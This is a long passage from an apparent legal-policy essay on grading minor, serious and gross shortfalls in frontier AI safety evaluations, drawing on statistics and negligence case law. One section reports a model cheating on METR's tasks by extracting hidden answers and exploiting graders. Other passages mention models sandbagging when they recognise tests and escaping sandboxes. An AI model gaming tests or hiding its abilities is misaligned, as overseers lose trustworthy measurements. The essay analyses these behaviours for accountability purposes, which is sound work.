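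Outside reviewers did not prevent the failures. QinetiQ had not read the work it supported, and TÜV SÜD depended on Vale for its fee. An outside certificate gives prosecutors more people to charge, but it can also complicate a prosecution by letting the company's managers argue that they relied on experts. That argument is weak if the managers knew that the experts had doubts or if they pressed the experts to sign.

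Causation was a problem in nearly every prosecution over deaths. The L'Aquila prosecutors had to show that particular people had stayed indoors because of what officials said, and the Brumadinho defendants blame the drilling. An inquiry such as Haddon-Cave's can conclude that better work would have saved the aircraft without having to prove it to the criminal standard. The Croydon prosecution avoided the problem because section 3 of the 1974 Act punishes exposing people to risk. That approach is probably the most useful precedent for AI, because a developer's poor testing may put many people at risk long before it demonstrably harms anyone.

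### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The largest obstacle is that AI has few settled benchmarks. An inspector can look up the rule on guarding a lathe, but there is no accepted figure for how much elicitation a test of biological risk needs. If staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had to work out a standard from general principles, HSE would treat it as interpretative. Even an extreme risk gap would then normally lead to an improvement notice rather than prosecution, unless the company had a bad record or had cut corners for profit.

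This could change fairly quickly. HSE counts published codes linked to legislation as established standards, and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI could play a similar role. A code that only calls for "state-of-the-art" testing would help less than one that specifies what a tester must do. In the Brumadinho case, the industry had a well-understood way of measuring safety, but the engineers still had room to argue for a lower minimum.

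The lack of a written standard does not always prevent a finding of serious fault. The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon had no standard procedure, yet Judge Barbier could find BP grossly negligent because pressure building in a supposedly sealed well indicates a leak. A few AI test results are almost as easy to interpret. If a model leaves its sealed test environment, the containment has failed, whatever the industry's usual practice is. A low score on a test of hacking skill is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to elicit it.

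The test of gross disproportion has a different problem because it requires some estimate of the risk. Suppose a precaution costs £100 million and would prevent an accident that kills 1,000 people, and a regulator values each life at £2 million. If the chance of the accident is one in ten, the precaution is worth £200 million and the developer clearly must adopt it. If the chance is one in 10,000, the precaution is worth only £200,000, and the cost is 500 times the benefit. AI experts' estimates of some catastrophic risks differ by at least as much as these two probabilities. HSE's bias towards safety helps when an estimate is imprecise, but it can't settle a disagreement that large.

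Engineers in older industries can also draw on long records of how parts fail, whereas developers may replace a frontier model within months, before such a record can build up. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a dam cannot do. A company could therefore follow every step an aviation engineer would take and still have weak evidence about how its model will behave.

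Feakins and colleagues argue that the basic methods of safety assessment do not depend on the technology, so an AI developer can still list the hazards, decide how serious each one is, record who made the decision and keep the analysis up to date. Kierans and colleagues cite a study that applied hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices to machine-learning systems and found problems. The methods remained workable only with continuous monitoring after release.

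Haddon-Cave did not need a numerical limit for fire risk to see that BAE Systems had left hazards open or that QinetiQ had not read the reports. A regulator could find the same procedural faults in an AI safety case today, but would have much more difficulty showing that a developer who had completed every step should have reached a different conclusion about the model.

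## What would minor, serious and gross shortfalls look like in technical terms?

To call an AI evaluation grossly inadequate, a court or regulator has to identify a particular fault, such as too few trials, testing the wrong version of the model or a result missing from the safety case. No regulator appears to have published a scale for grading such faults in frontier AI. British safety inspectors grade a breach by the risk it creates and by how clear the rule was. A scale for AI could similarly grade a fault by how much it changes what the evidence supports and by how obvious it would have been to a competent evaluator at the time.

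Under that approach, a shortfall is minor if a well-informed reader who learned of it would still reach the same conclusion about the model. It is serious if the conclusion no longer follows and the reader would want more work before release. It is gross if the conclusion fails, the possible harm is severe and any competent evaluator would have seen the problem. A developer that did see the problem and released the model anyway was probably reckless as well.

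In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) instead propose that courts examine the AI system's own observable features and treat its safety architecture as a proxy for the developer's standard of care. This could help after an accident in which no single human decision explains what the system did. It is less useful for judging a safety case, because a developer has no sound reason to rely on safeguards that nobody tested, even if they turn out to be good.

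The table applies the three grades to eight dimensions of the developer's work.

| Dimension | Minor | Serious | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Leaves out a remote risk and says so | Leaves out a risk that other leading developers routinely test | Leaves out a risk named in its own framework, although the previous model came close to the limit |
| Elicitation effort | Omits one useful technique | Gives the model so little time or so few tools that an ordinary attacker would do better | Treats a model's refusals as proof that it lacks the ability |
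| Statistical strength | Gives no margin of error, but readers can calculate it | Has too few independent trials for its claim | Claims a rate far below anything the trials could show |
| Match between tested and released model | Makes a small later update and estimates its effect | Releases a clearly more capable version without new tests | Presents an old version's results as those of the released model |
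| Soundness of the argument | Leaves out a step that readers can easily supply | Cites evidence that does not support the main claim | Makes a main claim that its own evidence contradicts |
| Independence of review | Uses a reviewer with a small, disclosed tie to the company | Gives the reviewer too little time or access to check the main claims | Calls a review independent after dictating its findings |
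| Treatment of contrary results | Mentions them but explains them too briefly | Dismisses them without a reason or a repeat test | Leaves out or deletes them |
| The developer's own thresholds | Meets a threshold but files the paperwork late | Loosens a threshold after seeing the result, for a weak reason | Releases a model that crossed the threshold and reports that it did not |

The grade of a shortfall depends on what the developer claims. A crude multiple-choice test does no harm if the safety case doesn't rely on it, but using the same test as the main reason for releasing the model is a serious shortfall.

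### Reporting standards as a yardstick

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published standard for describing such tests. It lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, and sets a "minimum" and a "full credit" level for them. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, including how the testers prompted the model and which tools it had. Full credit also requires details such as the limits on computing time. A developer can keep sensitive details out of the public report if an independent body confirms having seen them.

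A regulator could use these levels as rough grades, treating a report that meets the minimum but misses full credit as a minor shortfall and one that misses the minimum as a serious one. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer can satisfy every criterion while describing a badly flawed test, as long as outsiders can see the flaws.

The conversion would also put the whole industry at fault. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and the companies wrote them before STREAM existed. There were seven criteria that none of the three reports met. For example, no report gave full details of elicitation or stated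 concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. A court can find a whole industry careless, but it would struggle to say that one company fell very far below a standard that its best competitors also missed.

That could change if developers adopt STREAM or something like it. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, courts consider expert opinion and industry standards when deciding whether a developer was negligent. A breach of a protective statute can even be conclusive.

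For now, how serious a shortfall looks depends on which competitors a court chooses for comparison. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, grades developers' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with varied outside testers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. These grades are a campaign group's opinions, but they suggest that the same test could look careless compared with OpenAI's work and normal compared with Mistral's.

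### Weak elicitation

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one test set-up if it doesn't describe how testers drew out the ability. Models that fail without tools often succeed with them. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 research finding that a single technique, such as giving a model tools or having it reason step by step, can raise its score to that of a much larger model. A developer that tests without such a technique may therefore be describing a weaker model than the one its users will have.

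Even the format of the questions can hide an improvement between models. OpenAI tested o3 on an early form of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct choice. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% on this version and o1 scored 35%.

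A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. But OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out, so this was at most a minor shortfall at the time. A developer that used the easier format today without explaining why would have a much weaker excuse.

Safety training can also make tests understate a model's abilities. A model may refuse a question about pathogens that it could answer, and a user who gets around the refusal will get the answer. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. A developer can't assume that the version without safeguards will score higher. In two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 did better with them, possibly because the training that removed them had damaged its abilities.

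### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot break into company networks. It builds 60 simulated networks, lets the model attack each one once, and sees no successful attack. That does not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

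p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a task in all n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. For 60 trials the bound is about 4.9%, which means that a model with a true success rate of 4.9% would still fail all 60 one time in twenty.

An attacker can also try more than once, so the table's last column shows the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts if the true rate equals the bound.

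| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% |

A developer that ran 60 clean trials can honestly say the rate is probably below 5%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 clean trials or other evidence. The rate of one in ten million in the worked example from Buhl and colleagues would take about 30 million clean trials.

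The formula assumes that each trial provides new information. Suppose the developer built only six networks and let the model attack each one ten times. If the model does the same thing on every attempt at a given network, the developer effectively has six trials, and the bound rises from 4.9% to 39%. Usually the repeats are similar but not identical. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats and r is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 trials are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and the bound is about 24%.

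Weak elicitation has a similar effect but is harder to correct for, because testers can count repeats but can't calculate how much better someone else might do. If their set-up produces only a fifth of the successes that a skilled attacker would get, the true bound is five times higher, again about 24%. More trials won't necessarily help. If the model refuses every task, testers learn no more about its ability from 3,000 clean trials than from six. A model that recognises the test and deliberately holds back causes the same problem.

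Using these calculations, an expert witness can compare the claim in the safety case with the bound that the trials support, without giving the court a view on how dangerous AI is in general. A developer that claims 2% from 60 trials has made a mistake that a reviewer should have caught. A claim of 0.1% from the same trials is wrong by a factor of about 50, which any competent statistician would see.

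McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report a margin of error and the number of runs. They expect that in most cases the highest score will matter as well as the average, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

### The model and the reviewer

Developers often test a model while they are still training it, so the released version may be more capable than the one they tested. STREAM allows this if the report discloses it and estimates the difference in capability. It accepts a brief description in words, because there is no established way to measure the difference. A court would therefore have trouble deciding how good the estimate had to be, but it could easily tell whether the developer had made one.

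The 2026 paper *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* separates three things an outside reviewer needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. An honest reviewer who gets only the safeguarded version of the model for three days may still be unable to check whether it could help with an attack. If the developer then tells the public that independent experts found no danger, most of the fault lies in that statement.

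Complete independence is rare even among respected testers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluation reports, and METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it free access to their models. A tester can hardly examine an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, so a disclosed arrangement of this kind should count as a minor shortfall at most. The shortfall is more serious if the company can block publication or withdraw access after a bad result.

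McCaslin and colleagues note that developers' own safety teams have also faced time pressure, sometimes having only hours or days to consider results before a release. They ask companies to state how long the team had. That statement is useful evidence because a court can check it against dates and emails.

### Faults in the argument

A safety case can rest on good tests and still reach the wrong conclusion. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected faults from six published safety arguments. A defeater is anything that undermines a claim in a safety case. Several of the logical errors they describe, with examples from small drones, have close equivalents in AI:

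- **Arguing from ignorance** treats a lack of known faults as proof of health. A drone operator assumes that a battery is sound because it has never failed. An AI developer makes the same error if it calls its safeguards secure because nobody has yet broken them.
- **Hasty generalisation** stretches a small sample too far, as when someone predicts an eight-minute flight from two flights of one minute. A developer that tests a model on half-hour tasks and then lets it work alone for days has made a similar leap.
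- **Pseudo-precision** gives a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. A bound of 4.87% sounds scientific, but the decimal places mean nothing if the simulated networks were unlike real ones.
- **Omitting key evidence** and **ignoring counter-evidence** leave a true statement that misleads. "The model passed all our standard tests" is an example if it failed a non-standard one.

The taxonomy identifies errors but does not rank them, and the type of error does not determine whether a shortfall is minor, serious or gross. A hasty generalisation about spelling mistakes is trivial, but the same error about biological weapons could be gross. The taxonomy is also based on a small sample, because companies publish few safety cases.

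*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. If the model breaks into a simulated network, that rebuts the claim that it can't. If the testers find that their scoring software was broken, that undercuts the claim without showing that the model is dangerous.

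A developer that ignores either kind has a defective safety case, but ignoring a successful attack will usually look worse in court because the developer had direct evidence of danger. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each challenge to a safety case and how the engineers dealt with it. Such records would help an honest company show that it had considered a result and had a reason for rejecting it. They would also make it easier to prove that a company had left a known problem unresolved.

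Thresholds can also be a weak point, because a developer may decide what counts as dangerous only after seeing the score. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state in advance which results would change their conclusion, and ideally to register this with a credible outside body. Developers can still change their minds, but they have to do so openly.

The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety, even when the model's scores look high. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. Google DeepMind may have had good reasons for its conclusion, but readers could not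 infer them from the comparison it published.

### Weighing the cost of a better test

A court can ask whether a better test would have been worth the burden of running it. The usual formula comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

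For an evaluation, P is the amount by which the test would reduce the chance of harm. Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million and a developer skips it. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, an 80% chance that the test would find it, and a 5% chance that releasing the dangerous model would cause $1 billion of damage. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.4%, so the test would have prevented $4 million of expected damage. This is more than the test's cost, so the developer was negligent to skip it.

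Halving two of the guesses, to a 5% chance of a dangerous ability and a 2.5% chance of damage, lowers the combined probability to 0.1%. The test is then worth $1 million, and skipping it was reasonable. For a new kind of model, nobody has data good enough to choose between these sets of numbers, so the expert on each side could defend figures that would win the case.

Very large losses cause a different problem. If the possible damage is $10 trillion, reducing its probability by even one in a million is worth $10 million. Someone who takes such figures literally can justify almost any precaution, including many that would achieve nothing useful.

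The formula still works well when the precaution is very cheap. Adding a known test result to a safety case might take $1,000 of staff time, which is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of a $1 billion loss by more than one in a million. Disclosure could also delay a release worth far more than $1,000, but that delay would be a cost of dealing with the danger rather than of reporting it. This is a good reason to treat hiding a result as a more serious shortfall than failing to run an expensive test.

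### How common is honest error?

Careful people make many mistakes in AI tests, so courts will need to know roughly how many before treating an error as evidence of serious fault. Two audits of well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) give an indication.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that human developers had already screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that reject correct answers. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole set.

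FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the errors may not have changed a model's score, but the proportion is remarkable for a test that specialists wrote.

Neither benchmark measures dangerous abilities, and the error rate in tests that do is largely unknown. It may well be no lower, because developers keep many of those tests private, so fewer outsiders can check them. Models' scores on the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful for weapons, stopped rising well short of 100%, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is because the questions contain errors.

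The direction of an error also matters. A coding test that rejects correct answers makes a product look worse than it is, so the developer has a commercial reason to find the fault. In a test of hacking skill, the same fault makes the model look safer. If a programming error made 42% of the 60 simulated networks impossible to break into, only about 35 trials would be valid, and the upper bound would rise from 4.9% to 8.2%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems during training, which instead makes them look more capable.

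With error rates this high, most large tests probably contain mistakes, so finding one in an evaluation is very weak evidence of fault. Better evidence is whether the developer checked a sample of the tasks by hand, whether it investigated odd results, and what it did once it learned of the problem. OpenAI and Epoch both published what they had found. A developer that finds errors on a similar scale in its main safety test and keeps citing the old score can no longer claim to have made an honest mistake.

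### One test, three versions

The network test illustrates the grades. Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to release a model without extra safeguards only if the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is below 5%. Sixty independent trials with no successes are just enough to meet that condition.

In one version, the team gives the model good tools and removes its safeguards for the test. The model attacks 60 networks and fails every time. The team runs out of time to test it on networks that control industrial equipment. The company discloses this gap in the safety case, makes no claim about those networks, and blocks the model's use on them until it has finished testing.

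This is a minor shortfall because the evidence supports the conclusion, even though the conclusion is narrower than the company wanted. If the framework had not promised the industrial test, a regulator would probably only order the company to complete it. Harsher treatment could backfire. Ramakrishnan, in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks they don't yet understand. But admitting a gap does not make it safe. A company that announced it had never tested for biological risks and then released a powerful model to everyone would still be seriously at fault.

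In a different version, the team builds only six networks and has the model attack each one ten times, without specialist tools and with its safety training still active. The model fails all 60 attempts, and the company announces that extensive testing puts the success rate below 5%.

The true bound could be 39% from the repetition alone, and the missing tools make it worse. This is a serious shortfall because the release depended on a claim that the test could not support. The staff may have sincerely believed the claim, but good faith would not protect the company under SB 53 if the claim concerned a catastrophic risk and was unreasonable. The European Commission could also treat the test as a negligent failure to meet the state of the art. Whether the fault is gross depends on how obvious it was. If the transcripts contain many pages of refusals, any competent evaluator who read them would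 have known that the test had not measured hacking skill.

Now suppose the team runs the careful test and the model succeeds in none of the 60 trials. A week later an engineer gives the model a better tool and repeats the test, and the model breaks into nine of the 60 networks. A manager cites the first run in the safety case, omits the second and approves the release.

The new success rate is 15%, three times the company's limit. Combining the two runs would understate the danger, and even then the rate would be 7.5%, still above the limit. The release broke the framework, the public statement was misleading, and the manager knew both. This shortfall is gross, and the evidence of recklessness is strong. It may still not amount to manslaughter if someone dies, because a 15% chance of breaking into a simulated network falls short of an obvious risk of death.

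The manager's one plausible defence is that the second run was itself faulty, for example because the new tool accidentally gave the model the passwords. In that case the manager should have recorded the result, explained the fault and ordered another run. A company that did this would have committed a minor shortfall at most.

### Fixed numbers or open standards?

A legislature could put some of these figures into law, for instance by barring developers from releasing a model without 3,000 clean trials on each listed danger. Companies would know what they had to do, and a prosecutor could prove a breach by counting the clean trials. This would largely answer the complaint that nobody can tell in advance what "gross" means.

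A company can meet a numerical requirement without making anything safer. It could run 3,000 easy trials, repeat the same few tasks or test a model that refuses to take part. A simple rule would also miss details that can change the result. For example, two formats of the same virology test led to different conclusions about whether o3 had improved. A rule could specify the format, the tools and the degree of independence, but every added detail gives the company's lawyers more wording to dispute.

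Fixed numbers also go out of date quickly. A score that indicates danger this year may be ordinary next year. A test becomes useless once most models pass it, and errors in the test can also make it useless. A law passed in 2025 that relied on SWE-bench Verified would have required a test that OpenAI abandoned in early 2026.

Feakins and colleagues object to fixed standards more fundamentally, because safety cases come from a form of regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the company argues that it has met it. They criticise a proposal in the AI literature to turn successful arguments into hard rules, because a safety case has to change with the system and its setting. Buhl and colleagues also value this flexibility, and add that developers often know best which methods suit their own models.

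An open standard such as "adequate testing" avoids these problems but leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it. Detailed criteria still require some judgement. When Reed and colleagues graded the three model reports, two of them usually scored each test separately, then all three discussed the disagreements and settled most by consensus and a few by majority vote. Jurors applying the word "adequate" would probably disagree more than these specialists, who were using a detailed rubric that all three had helped to write.

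A mixture of exact rules and open standards seems better than either alone. The law can be exact about duties that don't depend on the state of the science: keeping records of every run, identifying the version tested, reporting the number of independent trials and the bound they support, and stating in advance which result would stop a release. These duties take little effort, are hard to game and are unlikely to become obsolete. The law can leave open how much elicitation is enough and how low the bound must be, and regulators can update those standards through guidance.

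This division would also affect the penalties. A company that deletes a run or misstates the version it tested has broken a clear rule, so a severe penalty would be fair even while the science is young. If a company reports everything but uses a method that other experts think is too weak, it has a genuine disagreement with them. It may still owe damages if someone is hurt, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that the shortfall was gross.

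## Who should judge how serious a shortfall is?

An expert witness can tell a court how evaluators normally test for hacking skill, whether a developer followed that practice, and what conclusions the developer's results can support. The judge or jury then decides whether the developer was negligent, and whether the negligence was gross. When a regulator imposes the penalty, its officials make that decision, and the developer can usually appeal.

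In practice the line is less clear. A statistician who testifies that any competent evaluator would have noticed an error almost tells the jury what to decide. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally allow this, but in a criminal trial an expert may not say whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires. The Supreme Court read that exception narrowly in *Diaz v. United States* (2024) and let an agent testify that most drug couriers know what they are carrying. So an evaluator could probably testify that most evaluators would recognise pages of refusals as a failed test, but not that the defendant recognised them as one.

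### When professional opinion settles the matter

In 1954 a London psychiatric hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant or restraints, and the convulsions broke his bones. At the trial in 1957, one doctor called the decision not to restrain him "foolhardy", according to *A responsible body of medical men* by MDDUS, a doctors' defence organisation, while other doctors testified that the hospital had acted properly. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The jury found for the hospital. Courts now widely use this rule, known as the Bolam test, to judge professional negligence in every field, according to *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, isurv's case summary for surveyors.

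The defendant needs support from only one responsible body of opinion. Lord Scarman explained in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* that a claimant does not win by finding an equally competent group that thinks the decision was wrong. The body supporting the defendant can also be small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of about 11 specialist spinal surgeons, although more than 1,000 surgeons worked in the wider fields.

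This rule is generous to AI developers. Suppose a claimant's expert says that a test for biological risk was far too weak, and the developer calls two evaluators from rival companies who test in the same way. Under *Bolam* the developer would have a good chance of winning. But a court might not apply *Bolam*, because AI evaluators have no common qualification or professional body. English judges have deferred less to ordinary trade practice. In *Cavanagh v Ulster Weaving* (1959), the House of Lords upheld a jury's finding of negligence although an expert had testified that the employer followed good practice.

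*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limits the Bolam test. Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho had serious trouble breathing in hospital, and no doctor came. He then suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into his airway. The House of Lords held that a judge can reject expert opinion that has no logical basis as not "reasonable or responsible" (quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). Lord Browne-Wilkinson added that this would very seldom be right. The Lords did not reject the expert opinion in Patrick's case, and the claim failed.

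Bolitho would help with faults that a judge can check. Even if a dozen evaluators testified that everyone in the field claims a success rate below 0.1% after 60 clean trials, the judge could see from simple arithmetic that 60 trials are too few to support that claim. Bolitho would help much less if the experts disagreed about how many days of elicitation a test needs, since either side could give sensible reasons.

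English law also separates the choice of a method from the duty to disclose. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks, whatever other doctors usually say. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient because she did not consider them appropriate. The court unanimously held that professional opinion decides which treatments are reasonable alternatives, using a test that Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) describes as "Bolam, as qualified by Bolitho". Doctors must tell patients about any treatment that counts as reasonable, even if they prefer another.

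The same division would suit AI. Evaluators could help decide which test methods are respectable, but a developer that hid an alarming result should not be able to defend itself by showing that its competitors hide theirs.

### When a whole industry is careless

The leading American case on custom, *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), concerns two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, which were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, but a gale caught them further north and two barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings that should have sent them into shelter.

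The tug owner argued that most tugs did not carry radios. Judge Learned Hand answered that common practice is usually reasonable, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He concluded that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission", and later courts still cite this conclusion (extracts in Go Syfert, *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*).

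Some tug companies already carried radios, so Hand did not need to condemn a universal custom. He reasoned that those companies were right and the others "too slack". That goes further than Britain's safety inspectors, who do not hold a whole industry to a high standard that only a few companies have adopted. If an American court followed Hand, one developer's decision to hire outside biologists for every release could immediately count against its rivals.

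But the inference was easier to draw for radios than it would be for AI tests. A receiver was cheap, and the benefit of a storm warning was obvious. A developer may run an expensive test that finds nothing useful, or run one mainly for publicity. A claimant should therefore have to show that the better test was available and would probably have found the danger, not just that a competitor ran it.

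Custom is a poor guide when only a handful of companies set it. They face the same commercial pressure to release quickly, and they hire from the same small group of researchers. If five developers copy each other's safety frameworks, their agreement is closer to one judgement than to five, whereas a thousand doctors in different hospitals may judge independently. If courts treated the developers' shared practice as conclusive, the companies could lower their own legal duties by all testing less. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, similarly calls over-deference to doctors "an abdication of judicial responsibility".

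Ignoring custom altogether would also be unfair, because a developer has to decide what to do before any court has ruled. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) note in *What's my role?* that published guidance can determine the outcome of a liability claim, but that there is little consensus on good practice for safe machine learning, despite many standards. Where there is so little consensus, a court should probably treat compliance with custom as some evidence of care, and give it more weight if the developer can explain why the custom makes sense.

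### What American courts require of an expert

In American federal courts, the judge decides whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Supreme Court gave judges this role in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The court suggested five considerations: whether the expert's method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the court extended the judge's role to engineers and other experts whose knowledge comes from experience.

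Rule 702 of the federal rules now contains the main requirements. Since December 2023, its text has made clear that the side calling the expert must show it is more likely than not that the opinion rests on enough facts and that the expert applied a reliable method reliably. The table applies the Daubert considerations to two opinions that a claimant might need.

| Consideration | "Sixty clean trials cannot support a claim of 0.1%" | "The testers did too little elicitation" |
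|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test it? | Yes, by calculation | Yes, if the expert can repeat the test with better tools |
| Peer review | Textbook statistics | Some papers, but many results appear only in company reports |
| Error rate | Known if the trials are independent | Largely unknown |
| Controlling standards | Yes | Voluntary standards for reporting, but none for how much is enough |
| General acceptance | Yes | Evaluators agree that elicitation matters, not on the amount |

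A judge would almost certainly admit the statistical opinion. The opinion about elicitation is more likely to be excluded unless the expert has rerun the test and made the model succeed, which the expert can do only if the developer has kept the model and allows access. Judges can also exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion, as the Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). An expert who concludes from a model's success in six simulated networks that it could shut down a hospital would face that objection.

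These rules tend to favour developers, because a claimant who has to prove that a test was inadequate usually loses without an expert. But they also limit the developer's witnesses. If the evidence is too thin for an expert to show that a model is dangerous, it may also be too thin to show that the model is safe, which matters when a statute puts the burden of proof on the developer.

State courts vary in how they test scientific evidence. California's judges ask whether the relevant scientists generally accept a new scientific technique, and New York's apply a similar test. If California's suit against OpenAI stays in a state court, a new way of measuring whether a model tends to escape could face a harder test than under *Daubert*, where general acceptance is only one consideration.

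### Three results from one evaluation

A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on one scoring decision (METR, 2026). METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take a person from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

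The model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used for grading. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
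|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all the figures come from the same attempts. Each method is reasonable in some way. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a failure makes sense for measuring honest programming skill. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case the low figure understates its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success overstates programming skill, but someone worried about a model breaking out of its test environment might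 care a lot about those successes.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. A court could therefore find that experts agree on the conclusion even though the main measurement has failed.

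One organisation made all three calculations, so they do not measure disagreement between experts. But opposing witnesses could each adopt a different one without making an arithmetic mistake. A developer that chose one method and disclosed the cheating would have a good defence under the Bolam test. If it published only the 11.3 hours as a firm measurement, the serious fault would be the omission, and a jury would not need to decide which scoring method was best.

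### How far do reviewers agree?

No published experiment appears to measure how often independent reviewers reach the same verdict on a frontier AI safety case. The closest evidence comes from Reed and colleagues, who graded three companies' model reports but did not judge whether any model was safe.

A proper experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give 20 safety cases, some with deliberate flaws, to several reviewers who do not confer, and ask each reviewer to grade the shortfall as minor, serious or gross. The rate of agreement alone would be misleading, because reviewers often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

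κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each approve 80% of the cases. If they chose at random, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 74%, kappa is only about 0.19, which is poor on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The result would help test the complaint that "gross" is too vague for criminal law. If good reviewers cannot agree on which safety cases are grossly inadequate, a conviction would depend on which experts the prosecutor found. High agreement would answer much of the complaint, though it would not prove the reviewers right, since they might share mistaken assumptions.

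### Judging an evaluation after a disaster

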